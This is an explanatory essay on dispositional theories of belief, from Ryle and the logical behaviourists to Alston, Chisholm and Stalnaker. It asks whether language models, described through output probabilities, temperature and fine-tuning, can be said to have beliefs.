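# Mental states as dispositions, and whether language models have beliefs

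## What does it mean to call a belief a disposition?

Calling a glass fragile means that it would shatter if something struck it, which can be true even if the glass never breaks. Philosophers call such a property a disposition, a readiness to respond in a certain way if a certain condition arises. Solubility and elasticity are also dispositions.

A woman who lives beside a frozen pond believes that the ice is dangerously thin. She still believes this at three in the morning, when she is asleep and not thinking about ice. If her son woke her to ask whether he could skate on the pond, she would say no, and if she had to get to the other side, she would walk round it. Dispositionalism is the view that her belief consists in "if-then" facts like these, rather than the facts merely being evidence of it. More generally, it holds that to believe, want or fear something is to be disposed to act,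 think and feel in certain ways under certain conditions.

A disposition's manifestation is the response it is a disposition to give, and its triggering condition (much of the literature says "stimulus condition") is the circumstance that brings out that response. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, applies these terms to the glass: fragility is the disposition, shattering the manifestation and striking the circumstance. Cracking presumably also counts as a manifestation of fragility, but it is less clear whether splintering or the collapse of a house of cards does, or whether twisting counts as a trigger. Because of such cases, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) distinguishes "conventional" names for dispositions, such as "fragile", which leave the trigger and manifestation unstated, from "canonical" names, which state both ("the disposition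 to break in response to being struck"). "Believes that the ice is thin" is a conventional name. People use it with confidence, though nobody could list all the triggers and responses it covers.

An occurrence, by contrast, is an event or process that happens at a particular time, such as a pang, a thought, an utterance or the shattering of the glass. English verbs often mark this difference. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is asleep, but "Corina is running a six-minute mile" can't. The first sentence is still false unless there are conditions in which the second would be true. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, whose *The Concept of Mind* (1949) is the best-known statement of the dispositional view, pointed out that "know" behaves like "runs" in this example, since people don't know something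 for two minutes, take a rest and then resume knowing it.

Ryle also warned against relying too heavily on the glass as a model. Brittleness and the smoking habit are what he called single-track dispositions, whose manifestations are all much alike, whereas a belief has no standard manifestation. Someone who believes that the ice is thin will readily tell others so, object when they deny it and draw conclusions from it, and will also tend to skate warily, to shudder and to picture accidents. These belong together because a description of each would include the words "thin ice". None of these is decisive alone. Ryle imagines a skater who keeps insisting, to others and to himself, that the ice will bear, while he stays near the edge, calls his children away from the middle and keeps an eye on the life-belts. Ryle thought that this conduct showed the skater's doubts, despite what he said.

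Believing is also a tendency rather than a skill. Ryle grouped "know" with words for abilities, because a person who knows something is equipped to get it right. He put "believe" nearer to words for motives and habits. A belief can be stupid, fanatical or half-hearted.

### Believing, wanting and fearing that something is so

Philosophers use "belief" for anything a person takes to be true, even something as mundane as that a coffee mug is on the desk. This is broader than the everyday use, in which "I believe so" often signals doubt. Most philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, which is a stance someone takes towards a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. Reports of belief have the form "S believes that p", where S is a person and p is a proposition. Reports of other attitudes replace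 "believes" with a verb such as "hopes" or "doubts". One skater may believe that the ice will hold, while another doubts it.

A belief that p differs from a desire that p in what is usually called direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, so if the woman by the pond believes the ice is thin and it is in fact thick, she has made a mistake. A desire is satisfied when the world matches it. If her son wants the ice to be thick and it is thin, his desire is unsatisfied, but he has made no error in having it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* also lists fear among the attitudes. To fear that the ice will break is, roughly, to think that it may break and to want it not to, usually with some unpleasant feeling, so fear fits this distinction less neatly than belief or desire does.

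Many philosophers distinguish "occurrent" beliefs from standing, or dispositional, ones. Suppose Harry thinks that plaid ties are hideous. When the thought comes to him, they would say that he believes it occurrently; the rest of the time, his belief is dispositional. A person can accept this distinction without being a dispositionalist, because a standing belief might be a sentence or record kept in memory until something calls it up. A strict dispositionalist would say that Harry's thought is a manifestation of his belief, not the belief itself, just as a glass's shattering is a manifestation of its fragility. By contrast, David Hume, in the eighteenth century, treated beliefs mainly as occurrences.

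### What the view was set against

Ryle's book argues against a view he called the "official doctrine", or "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine", and traced chiefly to Descartes. On this view every person has a public history of what happens to the body and a private history of what happens in the mind, which only that person can observe directly. Verbs such as "believe", "hope" and "dread" then report events in a stream of consciousness hidden from everyone else, or tendencies for such events to happen. Ryle objected that if this were so, no teacher, biographer or friend could ever be sure that such a verb applied to another person. Yet people apply these verbs to one another all day, mostly get them right, and know how to correct themselves when they do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, the objection applies equally to theories on which mental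 words stand for hidden computations or events in the brain. It is probably weaker against those theories, because people might recognise beliefs by their effects without knowing what produces them, just as they used the word "water" correctly for thousands of years before anyone knew what water was made of.

Dispositional views of this kind have had three main periods. In the 1930s the logical behaviourists, including Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel, hoped to translate all talk of minds into talk of observable behaviour and dispositions to behave. The project failed, and both men gave it up. Ryle's 1949 book counted silent thoughts, feelings and acts of imagination among the manifestations of a belief. Later writers have often called him a behaviourist anyway, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a mistake. From the 1960s to the 1980s many philosophers of mind mainly wanted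 to show that the mind is physical, and an account that explained beliefs partly in terms of other mental states did little to help. The present revival dates from about 2000 and is largely the work of Eric Schwitzgebel. His draft *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000) took inspiration from Ryle but gave much more prominence to dispositions to think and to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprise.

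The view that beliefs are dispositions remains a minority position. Schwitzgebel, who defends a version of it, judged in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) that the dominant view is probably representationalism, on which a belief is an inner representation with the right causal role. In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) argue that the older dispositional theory still fails with Schwitzgebel's changes.

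Dispositionalism draws some of its support from a thought experiment. A stranger named Rudolfo steps out of a spacecraft and settles in the United States, where he becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. Nobody knows what is inside his head, but it still seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points. A dispositionalist can say this is because he has the whole pattern of actual and potential behaviour that goes with the belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the example to a future AI that fits into human society just as smoothly, and suggests that most people would be strongly inclined to accept that it has beliefs. Both cases stipulate a complete match with human behaviour, whereas with an actual machine someone has to find out how much of the pattern is there.

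### What a language model is

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large arrangement of simple computing units joined by connections, each of which has a numerical weight. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe its basic operation as computing the probability of each possible next token given the tokens that came before. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. In symbols, the network computes

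P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

where everything to the right of the bar is the context. Given "To be or not to", a trained model will probably rank "be" first. Training adjusts the weights little by little, often over trillions of words of text, so that the predictions improve. To generate text, a program picks one token, adds it to the context and runs the network again.

The program could pick the most probable token every time. More often it samples, which means that it draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can receive different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the front-runner. The network gives each token a score z, and the program converts the scores into probabilities by the rule

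P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose that only "yes" and "no" are in play, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5 they become about 0.94 and 0.06, and at 2 about 0.67 and 0.33. As the temperature approaches zero, the output is "yes" practically every time.

A network trained only on prediction is good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions. Developers therefore train it further, or fine-tune it, typically on sample prompts with suitable responses and then on human rankings of its own responses. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can affect every later conversation. A system prompt is text that a developer or operator places at the start of the context, such as an instruction to act as a bank's customer assistant. It does not change the weights and affects only the conversations that contain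 it.

Many recent models also write out a stretch of reasoning before they answer. The reasoning consists of tokens like any others, and once it is there it forms part of the context for the answer. The probability of an answer a in a context c is therefore a sum over every piece of reasoning r that could come first:

P(a | c) = Σᵣ P(r | c) × P(a | c, r)

So a model that tends to give one answer at once may tend to give another after a page of working.

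The word "model" refers to the trained network, and an instance is one run of it on a particular context. A company may run many thousands of instances of one model at once, all with the same weights. The weights usually stay fixed during a conversation, so if a user tells one instance that the pond has frozen over, the others are unaffected unless a memory feature copies that information into their contexts.

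### Dispositions as probabilities

If we describe a language model in the same terms as the glass, the context is the triggering condition and the output is the manifestation. The model's dispositions are the probabilities of its outputs given its contexts. It has them even when no computer is running it, much as the woman by the pond has her belief while she sleeps. They are also unusually easy to inspect. A person would remember being asked the same question before, but a researcher can give a model the identical context a thousand times, count the answers, then change one word and count again.

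A single probability of this kind is far from enough for a belief. A model told that the ice on a pond is two centimetres thick might nearly always reply that skating there would be dangerous. But when asked in another conversation to plan a children's party at the same pond, with the same measurement among the details, it might schedule races across the middle. It would then have one of the dispositions that go with believing the ice is thin and lack another. Its words and conduct would be roughly the reverse of those of Ryle's skater. To say what the model believes, we need to know how far the pattern of dispositions extends.

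We cannot infer from a language model's training to predict tokens that predicting tokens is all it does, and that it therefore cannot have anything as sophisticated as a belief. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the "redescription fallacy". It ignores what fine-tuning adds, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. They also warn against inferring competence too quickly from good performance on a task. Such performance is only defeasible evidence of competence, and a small change of wording can sometimes make it collapse.

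If believing is being disposed in certain ways, does a system with those dispositions believe? A dispositionalist of the 1930s would have had only the system's behaviour to consider. The question is harder to answer on Schwitzgebel's version, which also counts dispositions to feel surprise or confidence, because text does not show whether the system that produced it feels anything. A representationalist would doubt that believing is a matter of dispositions, and would want to look inside the network before answering.

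## What is the difference between a categorical and a hypothetical statement about a mind?

A categorical statement reports that something is the case or is happening, while a hypothetical statement describes what would happen if some condition held. It is categorical to say that the woman by the frozen pond is lying on her left side at three in the morning, and hypothetical to say that if her son woke her and asked to skate, she would say no. "She believes that the ice is thin" looks categorical because it contains no "if", but in chapter V of *The Concept of Mind* Ryle argued that it is hypothetical, and that its form had misled philosophers into looking for a hidden event that it reports. He also described mixed statements, which report an event and describe it as the exercise of a disposition.

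### The evidence from grammar

Ryle began with verbs, and his observation about "know" also applies to "aspire". A curate can run for two minutes and stop for breath, but he can't aspire to be a bishop for two minutes and stop for breath. Similarly, nobody is ever busy possessing a bicycle. Place (1999), in *Ryle's Behaviorism*, traced these oddities to what linguists call aspect, the way a verb presents something as spread out over time. "Corina is running a six-minute mile" has the continuous aspect, and "Corina runs a six-minute mile" has the habitual. Verbs for dispositions take only the habitual aspect, which is why "she is knowing French" is ungrammatical.

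This is good evidence that knowing is not an activity. It is weaker evidence that knowing is a disposition, because plenty of things that are neither activities nor dispositions fail the same test. For example, a person can't have a scar for two minutes, take a rest and resume having it. But having a scar is not a disposition, because it doesn't consist in what would happen under certain conditions. Ryle admitted that calling a word dispositional says little more than that it does not stand for an episode, so he needed a further account of how such words work.

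Ryle used grammar to explain why theorists mistake believing for a private act. Some dispositional words have a matching verb for the event, so a baker may be baking now and a smoker may be smoking. But a grocer is never "grocing", only weighing tea or wrapping butter, and a solicitor is never "solicitoring", only drafting a will or defending a client. The words without a matching verb are the generic ones, whose manifestations vary widely. "Proud" is generic in this way. To show her heroine's particular kind of pride, Jane Austen had to describe what she did, said, thought and felt in many different situations. "Believe" is just as generic. A theorist who assumes that believing must have its own special act, but never observes anyone performing it, may conclude that people perform it in private. Ryle compared this to concluding that solicitors do their solicitoring behind locked doors.

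### Inference tickets

An old objection to talk of dispositions is that a thing either has an attribute or lacks it, whereas saying that sugar would dissolve in water seems both to give the sugar an attribute and to withhold it. On this view, the world contains only what exists and what happens, with no additional things that merely might happen. Ryle agreed with this view of the world, but he replied that true statements can do other things besides report facts.

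Ryle modelled hypothetical statements about a mind on scientific laws. A law is an open hypothetical, meaning that its "if" clause contains a word such as "any" or "whenever", so it covers cases it doesn't mention. Suppose bacteriologists establish that whenever a patient has a certain disease, a certain bacterium is present. They can then infer from a patient's symptoms what the microscope will show, explain the symptoms, and try to cure them by killing the bacteria. Ryle called a law an "inference ticket", meaning a licence to move from one statement of fact to another. Someone who could recite the law but never make such an inference would not have learned it.

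"John Doe knows French" is about one man, so it is not a law, but it is open in a similar way because it covers any French newspaper and any French speaker he might meet. If we learn that he has read a telegram in French, the statement lets us infer that he understood it. The statement is also rather loose. Nobody would take it back because he failed to answer a French question while drunk, asleep or in a panic, or because he mistranslated a highly technical treatise. People expect only that he will usually cope with most ordinary French.

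Many readers will feel that something must be going on in John Doe to make the inference a good one. Ryle compared this to the idea that trains of thought need rails to run on, and argued that it leads to a regress. We already predict what John Doe will understand without having found any rails. If they exist, we infer them from the success of our predictions, and that inference would need rails of its own. This argument works against anyone who holds that no inference is legitimate until its hidden connection has been found. It doesn't show that nothing is going on in John Doe, or settle whether a disposition must have some underlying state.

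In 1957 the logician Peter Geach mocked Ryle's view that dispositional statements are inference tickets. On that view, he said, "the rubber has begun to lose its elasticity" would be about the approaching expiry of a ticket and not about a change in the rubber. Ryle had already used almost the same sentence to show that dispositional statements can have tenses, and had said that tickets may be short-term. This deals with the grammar, but Geach still has a point, since the ticket expires because the rubber has changed. Place, who reports the exchange, thought Ryle's mistake was to treat a conditional as a link between two truths, so that one may infer "the glass broke" from "the glass was struck". Place thought the link was between the striking and the breaking themselves. If so, a dispositional statement is as much about the world as a categorical one, although it is about what depends on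 what.

### Capacities and tendencies

Hypothetical statements differ in strength. If someone tells us that "Fido tends to howl when the moon shines", we can expect howling when it does. If they say only that "Fido can howl when the moon shines", we just can't count on silence. Roughly, according to Ryle, saying that something tends to happen means that it is a good bet, while saying that it can happen means only that we can't be certain it won't. Whatever tends to happen can happen, but something can happen without tending to.

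"Can" has a stronger sense when it describes a skill. A child who can spell a word gets it right nearly every time, and not by luck. The same child can also misspell the word, but that is a liability, not a skill. Ryle's grouping of knowledge with skills and belief with tendencies also fits the words we use for frauds. We call someone who fakes a skill a charlatan, and someone who fakes a motive or habit a hypocrite. We also ask how a person knows something but why they believe it, much as we ask how someone ties a clove hitch but why they always tie granny knots.

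### Statements that are both

Some statements about minds fit neither group. One example is "she is reading attentively". Ryle argued that this does not report two activities, reading and an inner act of attending. A person who hums while walking can stop walking and keep humming, but nobody can stop reading a page and keep attending to her reading of it. He also argued that if attending to an activity meant inspecting it, the inspecting could itself be attentive or careless, and attentive inspecting would need a further act of inspecting, and so on without end.

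Attention happens at particular times. It starts and stops, it can be tiring, and a teacher can sensibly order a pupil to pay attention, but not to be likely to do things. These facts count against the opposite theory, that "attentively" is purely hypothetical, though the theory does fit how we usually find out whether someone was reading attentively. We ask her questions afterwards, and if she can't say what the chapter was about and is surprised to hear something that was in it, we conclude that she wasn't paying attention.

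Ryle concluded that not every statement is either categorical or hypothetical. He called the exceptions "semi-hypothetical" or "mongrel categorical". For example, "She is reading attentively" reports one event, her reading, but also implies that she was ready to do that and other things the occasion might have called for, such as spotting a contradiction. Such statements can also be about things other than minds. "The bird is flying south" and "the bird is migrating" may report the same flight, but someone who says the bird is migrating also explains the flight and predicts more of it. Saying "you would miss the last train" to someone who has just missed it both reports the failure and implies that it was typical.

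Descriptions of moods work the same way. Calling someone frivolous this evening means that he is ready to joke more than usual, laugh at other people's jokes and rush through serious business. It usually also implies that he has already done something that shows this readiness.

A mixed statement describes an event as the exercise of a disposition. Ryle denied that it can be analysed as a categorical statement and a hypothetical one joined by "and", and one of his examples shows why. A soldier fixes his bayonet at the moment his sergeant gives the order. He is obedient and would have fixed it if he had heard the order, but he did not hear it and was only amusing himself. It is true that he fixed the bayonet and that he was disposed to obey, but "He obeyed the order" is false, because he did not fix the bayonet as an exercise of that disposition.

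Even so, the migrating bird is not paying attention to anything, so Ryle had to explain how the soldier differs from it. At least part of his answer was that the soldier has learned from lessons and has not forgotten them. Real lessons, unlike drill, prepare a person for situations the lessons did not cover. A child who can only recite the multiplication table from start to finish, for example, has barely begun to learn it.

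Place had attacked this part of the theory in 1954, and his objections are strong. People attend to many things besides their own activities, such as a distant noise. Attending to a task is also different from being ready to do it well. A beginner may concentrate as hard as possible and still fail, and an expert ball player will fail if he concentrates on the muscles of his arm instead of the ball. Place concluded that words for attention refer to an inner process, which he later argued was a brain process. He did not dispute Ryle's account of belief and knowledge. His objections also do not affect the example of the soldier's obedience, which does not depend on the claim that attention is only readiness.

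### Ten statements sorted

The table applies the distinction to a quiz contestant and a language model that have each been asked, "What is the capital of France?"

| Statement | Kind | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| She said "Paris". | Categorical | She said something else, or nothing. |
| A tune was running through her head. | Categorical | There was no tune. |
| She would say "Paris" if asked again. | Hypothetical | If asked again, she would say something else. |
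| She knows that Paris is the capital of France. | Hypothetical | She could not be relied on to get it right. |
| She answered from knowledge. | Mixed | She did not answer, or she guessed, or she copied. |
| It printed "Paris". | Categorical | It printed something else, or nothing. |
| The network computed a score for "Paris". | Categorical | No such computation took place. |
| It would print "Paris" if asked again. | Hypothetical | If asked again, it would print something else. |
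| It tends to keep to "Paris" when a user insists on Lyon. | Hypothetical | It usually gives way. |
| It answered from knowledge. | Mixed | It did not answer, or the answer was a fluke, or it copied. |

A categorical statement can report something private, such as a tune in someone's head. Ryle accepted that people have tunes in their heads and pictures in their mind's eye, but he objected to treating beliefs the same way. "She knows that Paris is the capital of France" contains no "if", and it is hypothetical only if Ryle is right about what "know" means. He would probably also have doubted that "she said 'Paris'" is purely categorical, since he thought that most of the usual examples of categorical statements are really mixed. Saying "Paris", rather than just making the noise, normally involves being ready to explain which city one meant.

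The statement that the network computed the score is categorical, because it reports an event that happened at a particular time. The program then derives a probability from the score, and a statement such as "The probability of 'Paris' in this context is 0.9" is hypothetical, because it describes what would happen over many draws, of which about nine in ten would be "Paris".

The statement "It answered from knowledge" can be false in the most ways. Suppose that a model, asked for the capital of France, gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.6 and "Paris" 0.4, and random sampling produces "Paris". The model printed the right answer by luck. Ryle said that to tell whether a marksman hit the bull's eye by skill or luck, we should look at his later shots, his past record and the advice he gives his neighbour about the wind. With the model, we could repeat the question, reword it, or ask where a visitor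 to the French parliament should book a hotel. Showing that the model can print "Paris" wouldn't help, because a program that samples can print almost any word. The relevant sense of "can" is the one in "can spell", which implies getting words right reliably.

The soldier's case has a parallel in language models. Suppose a model prints "Paris" when its context includes an encyclopedia article naming Paris as the capital, and that it would have printed "Paris" without the article. The event and the disposition are both present, but the model may still have copied the answer. A single output doesn't show whether the model has the disposition or where its answer came from. To test whether it copied, an experimenter could change "Paris" to "Lyon" in the article and run the model again. If the answer changed to "Lyon", the original answer probably depended on the article.

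### Does a dispositional concept describe a purely dispositional state?

Ryle never defined his terms exactly, but Alston (1971) did in *Dispositions and Occurrences*. A predicate is what we say of a subject, such as "believes that his boss is coming to dinner". On Alston's definition, a predicate is purely dispositional if and only if applying it to someone means the same as one or more subjunctive conditionals, which are statements about what would happen if something were so. The "if" part of each conditional gives a situation, and the rest gives the person's reaction to it. In this example, one conditional might be that if the man wanted to please his boss, knew that his boss liked Scotch and knew that he had none himself, he would buy some. A predicate is purely occurrent if and only if applying it asserts only that the person is doing or undergoing something at the moment, and implies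 nothing about how he would react to anything.

Alston defined dispositional and occurrent predicates so that no predicate can be both. He then asked whether the states they describe also exclude each other. Ryle moved freely from the claim that our concept of a skill is dispositional to the claim that a skill is not an occurrence. This inference requires the principle that a state we can pick out with a purely dispositional predicate cannot also be an occurrence, which Alston called the Exclusiveness Principle.

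Things usually have features that our concepts of them leave out. People might once have understood an electric current only as whatever passes along a wire under certain conditions and shocks a finger that touches it. The current could still have been a stream of particles. Similarly, "believes that the boss is coming" might mean only that certain conditionals are true of the man, while the state that makes them true is a condition of his brain, or even an event in it.

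To go further, Alston needed a way of counting states. He proposed that two descriptions pick out the same state when what they describe makes exactly the same difference to what the person or thing causes and undergoes. Counting a separate state for every predicate with a different meaning would give too many. For example, a man who believes that a plane leaves for Paris at 11:30 would try to board it if he wanted above all to reach Paris and knew of no other way, and would try to sabotage it if he wanted above all to stop flights to Paris and thought that sabotage would do it. Countless such conditionals are true of him, and it is hard to believe that he acquired a separate state for each when he read the timetable. On Alston's proposal, if some structure in the man's brain gives him all the dispositions that go with the belief, the belief is that structure, described in another way.

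He extended the point to occurrences. A flash of light is an occurrence because it is brief, even if it does not change while it lasts. So a moment's attention to a tennis stroke can be an occurrence even if "attending" is a purely dispositional word. A carpenter who concentrates for hours on building a bookcase is ready to steady a board at one stage and to correct his hammer at another. His concentration is a process because it is a series of changes in which he gains and loses such dispositions.

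Alston seems right that nobody can work out from the meaning of "believe" alone what a belief is made of or whether it is an event. Brian Medlin had already accused Ryle in 1967 of confusing questions about concepts with questions about things. Place, who was largely sympathetic to Ryle, counted this among the most serious and least defensible charges against him.

The positive claim, that the belief is the brain structure, is less secure. The structure that makes a window pane fragile presumably also affects how well the pane conducts heat, while fragility seems to concern only breaking. By Alston's test, the structure and the fragility would then be two states. He could reply that fragility does affect the conduction of heat, because fragility is the structure, but this assumes what the test was supposed to establish. Alston described his way of counting states only as a reasonable choice,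 but a reasonable alternative is enough to show that the Exclusiveness Principle needs an argument, which Ryle had not given.

Some of Ryle's arguments don't depend on that principle. His regress argument about inspecting, if sound, shows that attending is not an inner act of inspecting, whatever the word "attend" means. Ryle also pointed out that a golfer enjoys a whole game, including the stretches between his glows of excitement, so the enjoyment can't be the glows. Alston agreed that arguments like these are about the states themselves. But each rules out only one candidate for the hidden event, and neither rules out a condition of the brain.

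### Was Ryle a behaviourist?

In his last chapter Ryle predicted that readers would call the trend of his book behaviourist, and said the label was harmless. Philosophers still disagree about whether it is accurate. Place thought it was, provided that it refers to a view about language and not to a programme for psychology, on which Ryle passed no judgement. The view assumes that language exists mainly to tell other people about a shared world, and that children learn basic words by being shown what they apply to. If both assumptions are true, words like "believe" must serve mainly to describe and explain what other people visibly say and do. On Place's reading, Ryle still allows a few words, such as those for pains and mental images, to refer to private events.

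Julia Tanney, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Ryle, rejects the label "behaviourist" for him. She opposes the common reading that Ryle thought statements about minds could be translated, without loss of meaning, into conditionals about behaviour. *Ryle and Behaviorism* (2012) reports that the philosopher Jason Stanley defends that reading in his book *Know How*. Lyons (2017), in *Ryle, Gilbert (1900–76)*, also says that Ryle recommended a behaviouristic analysis, and that Ryle later became preoccupied with reflective thinking because it seemed to escape that analysis.

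Tanney points out that an endless list of things Jones might infer, imagine, say and do could bear out "Jones believes the earth is round." The length of the list does not settle whether the statement is purely dispositional, since Alston was willing to call a predicate purely dispositional even if no finite list of conditionals could capture it. The kinds of things on the list matter more. Jones may be imagining something while he sits still, and no description of his movements would include that. The looseness of "knows French" is also a reason to doubt that such statements can be translated into conditionals, because no exact conditional about newspapers or telephone calls follows from it. Each such conditional has exceptions, and people judge them case by case.

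Ryle therefore seems to have been a behaviourist in Place's sense but not in the sense that Tanney rejects. He thought that words for beliefs get their use from public conduct, but he offered no method for replacing those words with descriptions of conduct. Such a method would have to deal with more than behaviour, since even Alston's single conditional about the Scotch includes, in its "if" clause, something the man wants and two things he knows.

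## Can a belief be translated into if-then statements about behaviour?

The logical behaviourists of the 1930s, among them Carl Hempel, failed to translate statements about beliefs into statements about behaviour. Most philosophers now think nobody could do this even for one belief, because what people do depends on what they want and what else they believe. They still disagree about how much of the dispositional view can still be defended.

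According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, Hempel claimed that all meaningful psychological statements are "translatable into statements that do not involve psychological concepts". He claimed this because, like other logical positivists, he held that the meaning of a scientific statement lies in the observations that would verify it. We can observe only another person's behaviour and the state of their body, so on this view any meaningful statement about their mind has to be about those things. An editor's note in Hempel (2000), a collection of his essays, gives the example "Otto has a toothache". Hempel thought that logic alone guaranteed that some sentence in the language of physics was equivalent to this one, and that empirical research would have to find out which. This is an unusual idea of translation, since a translator normally has to know what both sentences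 mean.

### Carnap's burnt match

The programme had trouble defining even words much simpler than "believes". The obvious definition of "soluble in water" is that a thing is soluble if and only if, whenever it goes into water, it dissolves. Carnap (1936), in *Testability and Meaning*, tried this definition on a wooden match that he had completely burnt the day before without ever putting it in water. The definition uses the material conditional, on which "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Since the match never goes into water, "whenever the match goes into water, it dissolves" is true, and the definition wrongly counts the match as soluble.

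It would be even worse to define belief in a similar way, so that believing something meant saying "yes" whenever anyone asked about it. Nobody has ever asked Otto whether the number of tiles on his roof is even, or whether it is odd, so under this definition he would believe both.

Carnap's solution was to put the test first. Instead of a definition he proposed what he called a bilateral reduction sentence:

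x goes into water at time t ⊃ (x is soluble ≡ x dissolves at t)

Here "⊃" means "if … then" and "≡" means "if and only if". So the formula means that if a thing goes into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The formula is true of the burnt match too, but it no longer follows that the match is soluble, or that it isn't. Carnap could still call the match insoluble because it was wood.

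But we can't use a reduction sentence to determine whether something is soluble if it never goes into water. So by 1936 Carnap, one of the leaders of the programme, had accepted that even "soluble" can't, in general, be strictly translated into words for water and dissolving.

Carnap also allowed a word to have one test for applying it and a different test for withholding it. He noticed that such a pair of tests can imply a claim about the world. Suppose we say that anyone who takes an umbrella on going out believes that it is raining, and that anyone who answers "no" to "Is it raining?" does not believe it. It follows that nobody answers "no" while setting out with an umbrella. One liar is enough to refute this, or one person who uses an umbrella against the sun. Later writers such as Alston used statements about what would happen if a test were carried out, which are not true merely because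 nobody has carried it out. This solves the problem with the match, but a liar would still refute the claim about umbrellas.

### Acting as if it were true

The Cambridge philosopher R. B. Braithwaite proposed a more flexible account in the early 1930s. He suggested that to believe a proposition is to entertain it and to be ready to act as if it were true. The same belief can therefore lead to different movements. Someone who is ready to act as if it were raining may take an umbrella, bring in the washing or drive more slowly, depending on the occasion.

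Braithwaite held that a belief shows itself in action only together with the person's wants, needs, intentions and drives, which he called the "springs of action". Ruth Barcan Marcus defended a similar formula in 1990, which *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes as an example of the dispositional view. On her account, a believer is disposed to act as if something were so in certain circumstances, which include the believer's own desires and needs.

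Both formulas are plausible, but neither translates a belief into statements about behaviour alone, because their "if" clauses mention wants and needs. A behaviourist would have to translate those as well.

### Why Otto takes no umbrella

In 1957 Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach separately argued that a belief can't be translated into if-then statements about behaviour without mentioning other mental states. Schwitzgebel illustrates Chisholm's objection with a man called Geronimo, who believes that his aunt will arrive at the railway station in twenty-five minutes. Geronimo is disposed to fetch her only if he wants to and isn't too confused about the way. Geach used the story of Samuel Johnson, who once stood bareheaded in the rain in Uttoxeter market as a penance. A man who stands there without a hat before the shower starts may well be expecting rain, but nobody could tell this from his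 behaviour without knowing that he wants to do penance.

Suppose Otto believes it is raining, and a behaviourist translates this as "If Otto goes out, he will take an umbrella." Otto could still go out without one for many reasons, and the behaviourist has to add a condition to the "if" to rule out each of them.

| Why Otto takes no umbrella | Clause to add | What the clause mentions |
|---|---|---|
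| He enjoys walking in the rain. | He wants to stay dry. | A desire |
| He thinks the umbrella leaks. | He believes that the umbrella would keep him dry. | A belief |
| He thinks he left it at the office. | He believes that it is within reach. | A belief |
| He thinks the door leads to a covered car park. | He believes that he is about to go outdoors. | A belief |
| He would rather have both hands free for his cello. | He wants nothing else more that the umbrella would get in the way of. | All his other desires |
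| The rain has slipped his mind. | He has the rain in mind as he leaves. | A thought |

Every clause mentions another mental state, and anyone could keep adding rows. Translating the clauses into statements about behaviour brings in mental states again. "He wants to stay dry" would become something like "If he believed that it was raining, he would take shelter", which mentions the belief we started with. "If someone asked whether he wanted to stay dry, he would say yes" holds only if he wants to be truthful and understands the question. Schlosser, in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, treats this circularity as a deeper problem than the length of the list, because even a complete list would contain words for mental states.

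A behaviourist might hope to do better with speech, since saying "It is raining" seems tied to one belief in a way that taking an umbrella is not. In *Perceiving*, Chisholm considered A. J. Ayer's suggestion that a man believes that there are unicorns if, among other things, he is disposed to utter sentences with words that refer to unicorns. This helps only if we can explain "refer" without using "believe". Carnap had tried to do so by proposing, roughly, that the German speaker Karl's word "Hund" applies to whatever meets Karl's condition for being willing to call a thing "Hund".

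Chisholm replied that Karl might mistake a fox for a dog and call it "Hund", and the fox would then meet the condition. We could try to allow for mistakes by counting only what usually makes Karl willing to use the word. But if this is the only fox Karl has ever met, it would follow that his word for foxes, "Fuchs", does not apply to it. The natural repair is to ask what Karl must believe about a thing to be willing to call it "Hund", but "believe" is the word we wanted to explain. Carnap later agreed that we should define reference in terms of belief.

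Chisholm's argument also applies to the phrase "ready to act as if it were raining". He pointed out that "James believes there are tigers in India" implies neither that there are tigers in India nor that there aren't. He called such sentences intentional, and argued that descriptions of purely physical things never need them. "Ready for rain" is intentional too, even though it sounds like a description of behaviour, because a person can be ready for rain that never comes.

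The objection seems decisive against translating beliefs one at a time. Beliefs could still be dispositions, because ordinary dispositions also depend on further conditions. Sugar, for example, doesn't dissolve in water already saturated with sugar. But a chemist can describe that condition without using the word "soluble", while nobody has managed to describe Otto's other states without words like "want" and "believe".

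### Defining belief and desire together

If neither belief nor desire can be defined without the other, perhaps we should define them together. Robert Stalnaker did so in 1984, in a passage that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote. Desiring P means being disposed to do what would tend to make P true if all one's beliefs were true. Believing P means being disposed to do what would tend to satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. Both definitions apply whatever one's other beliefs and desires are.

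Stalnaker's definition deals with nearly every row of the table. If Otto enjoys getting wet, going out without an umbrella is a good way to get what he wants in a world where it is raining. If he wants to stay dry but thinks his umbrella is at the office, walking close to the shopfronts is a good way to stay dry in a world where it is raining and the umbrella is at the office. The only remaining exception is the case where the rain has slipped his mind, and the word "tend" in the definition leaves some room for it.

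The two sentences are circular, but circular definitions can sometimes still determine what they define. The equations x = 10 − y and y = x − 4 each define one unknown in terms of the other, and together they give x = 7 and y = 3. But if the second equation were y = 10 − x, it would only restate the first, and infinitely many pairs of numbers would satisfy both.

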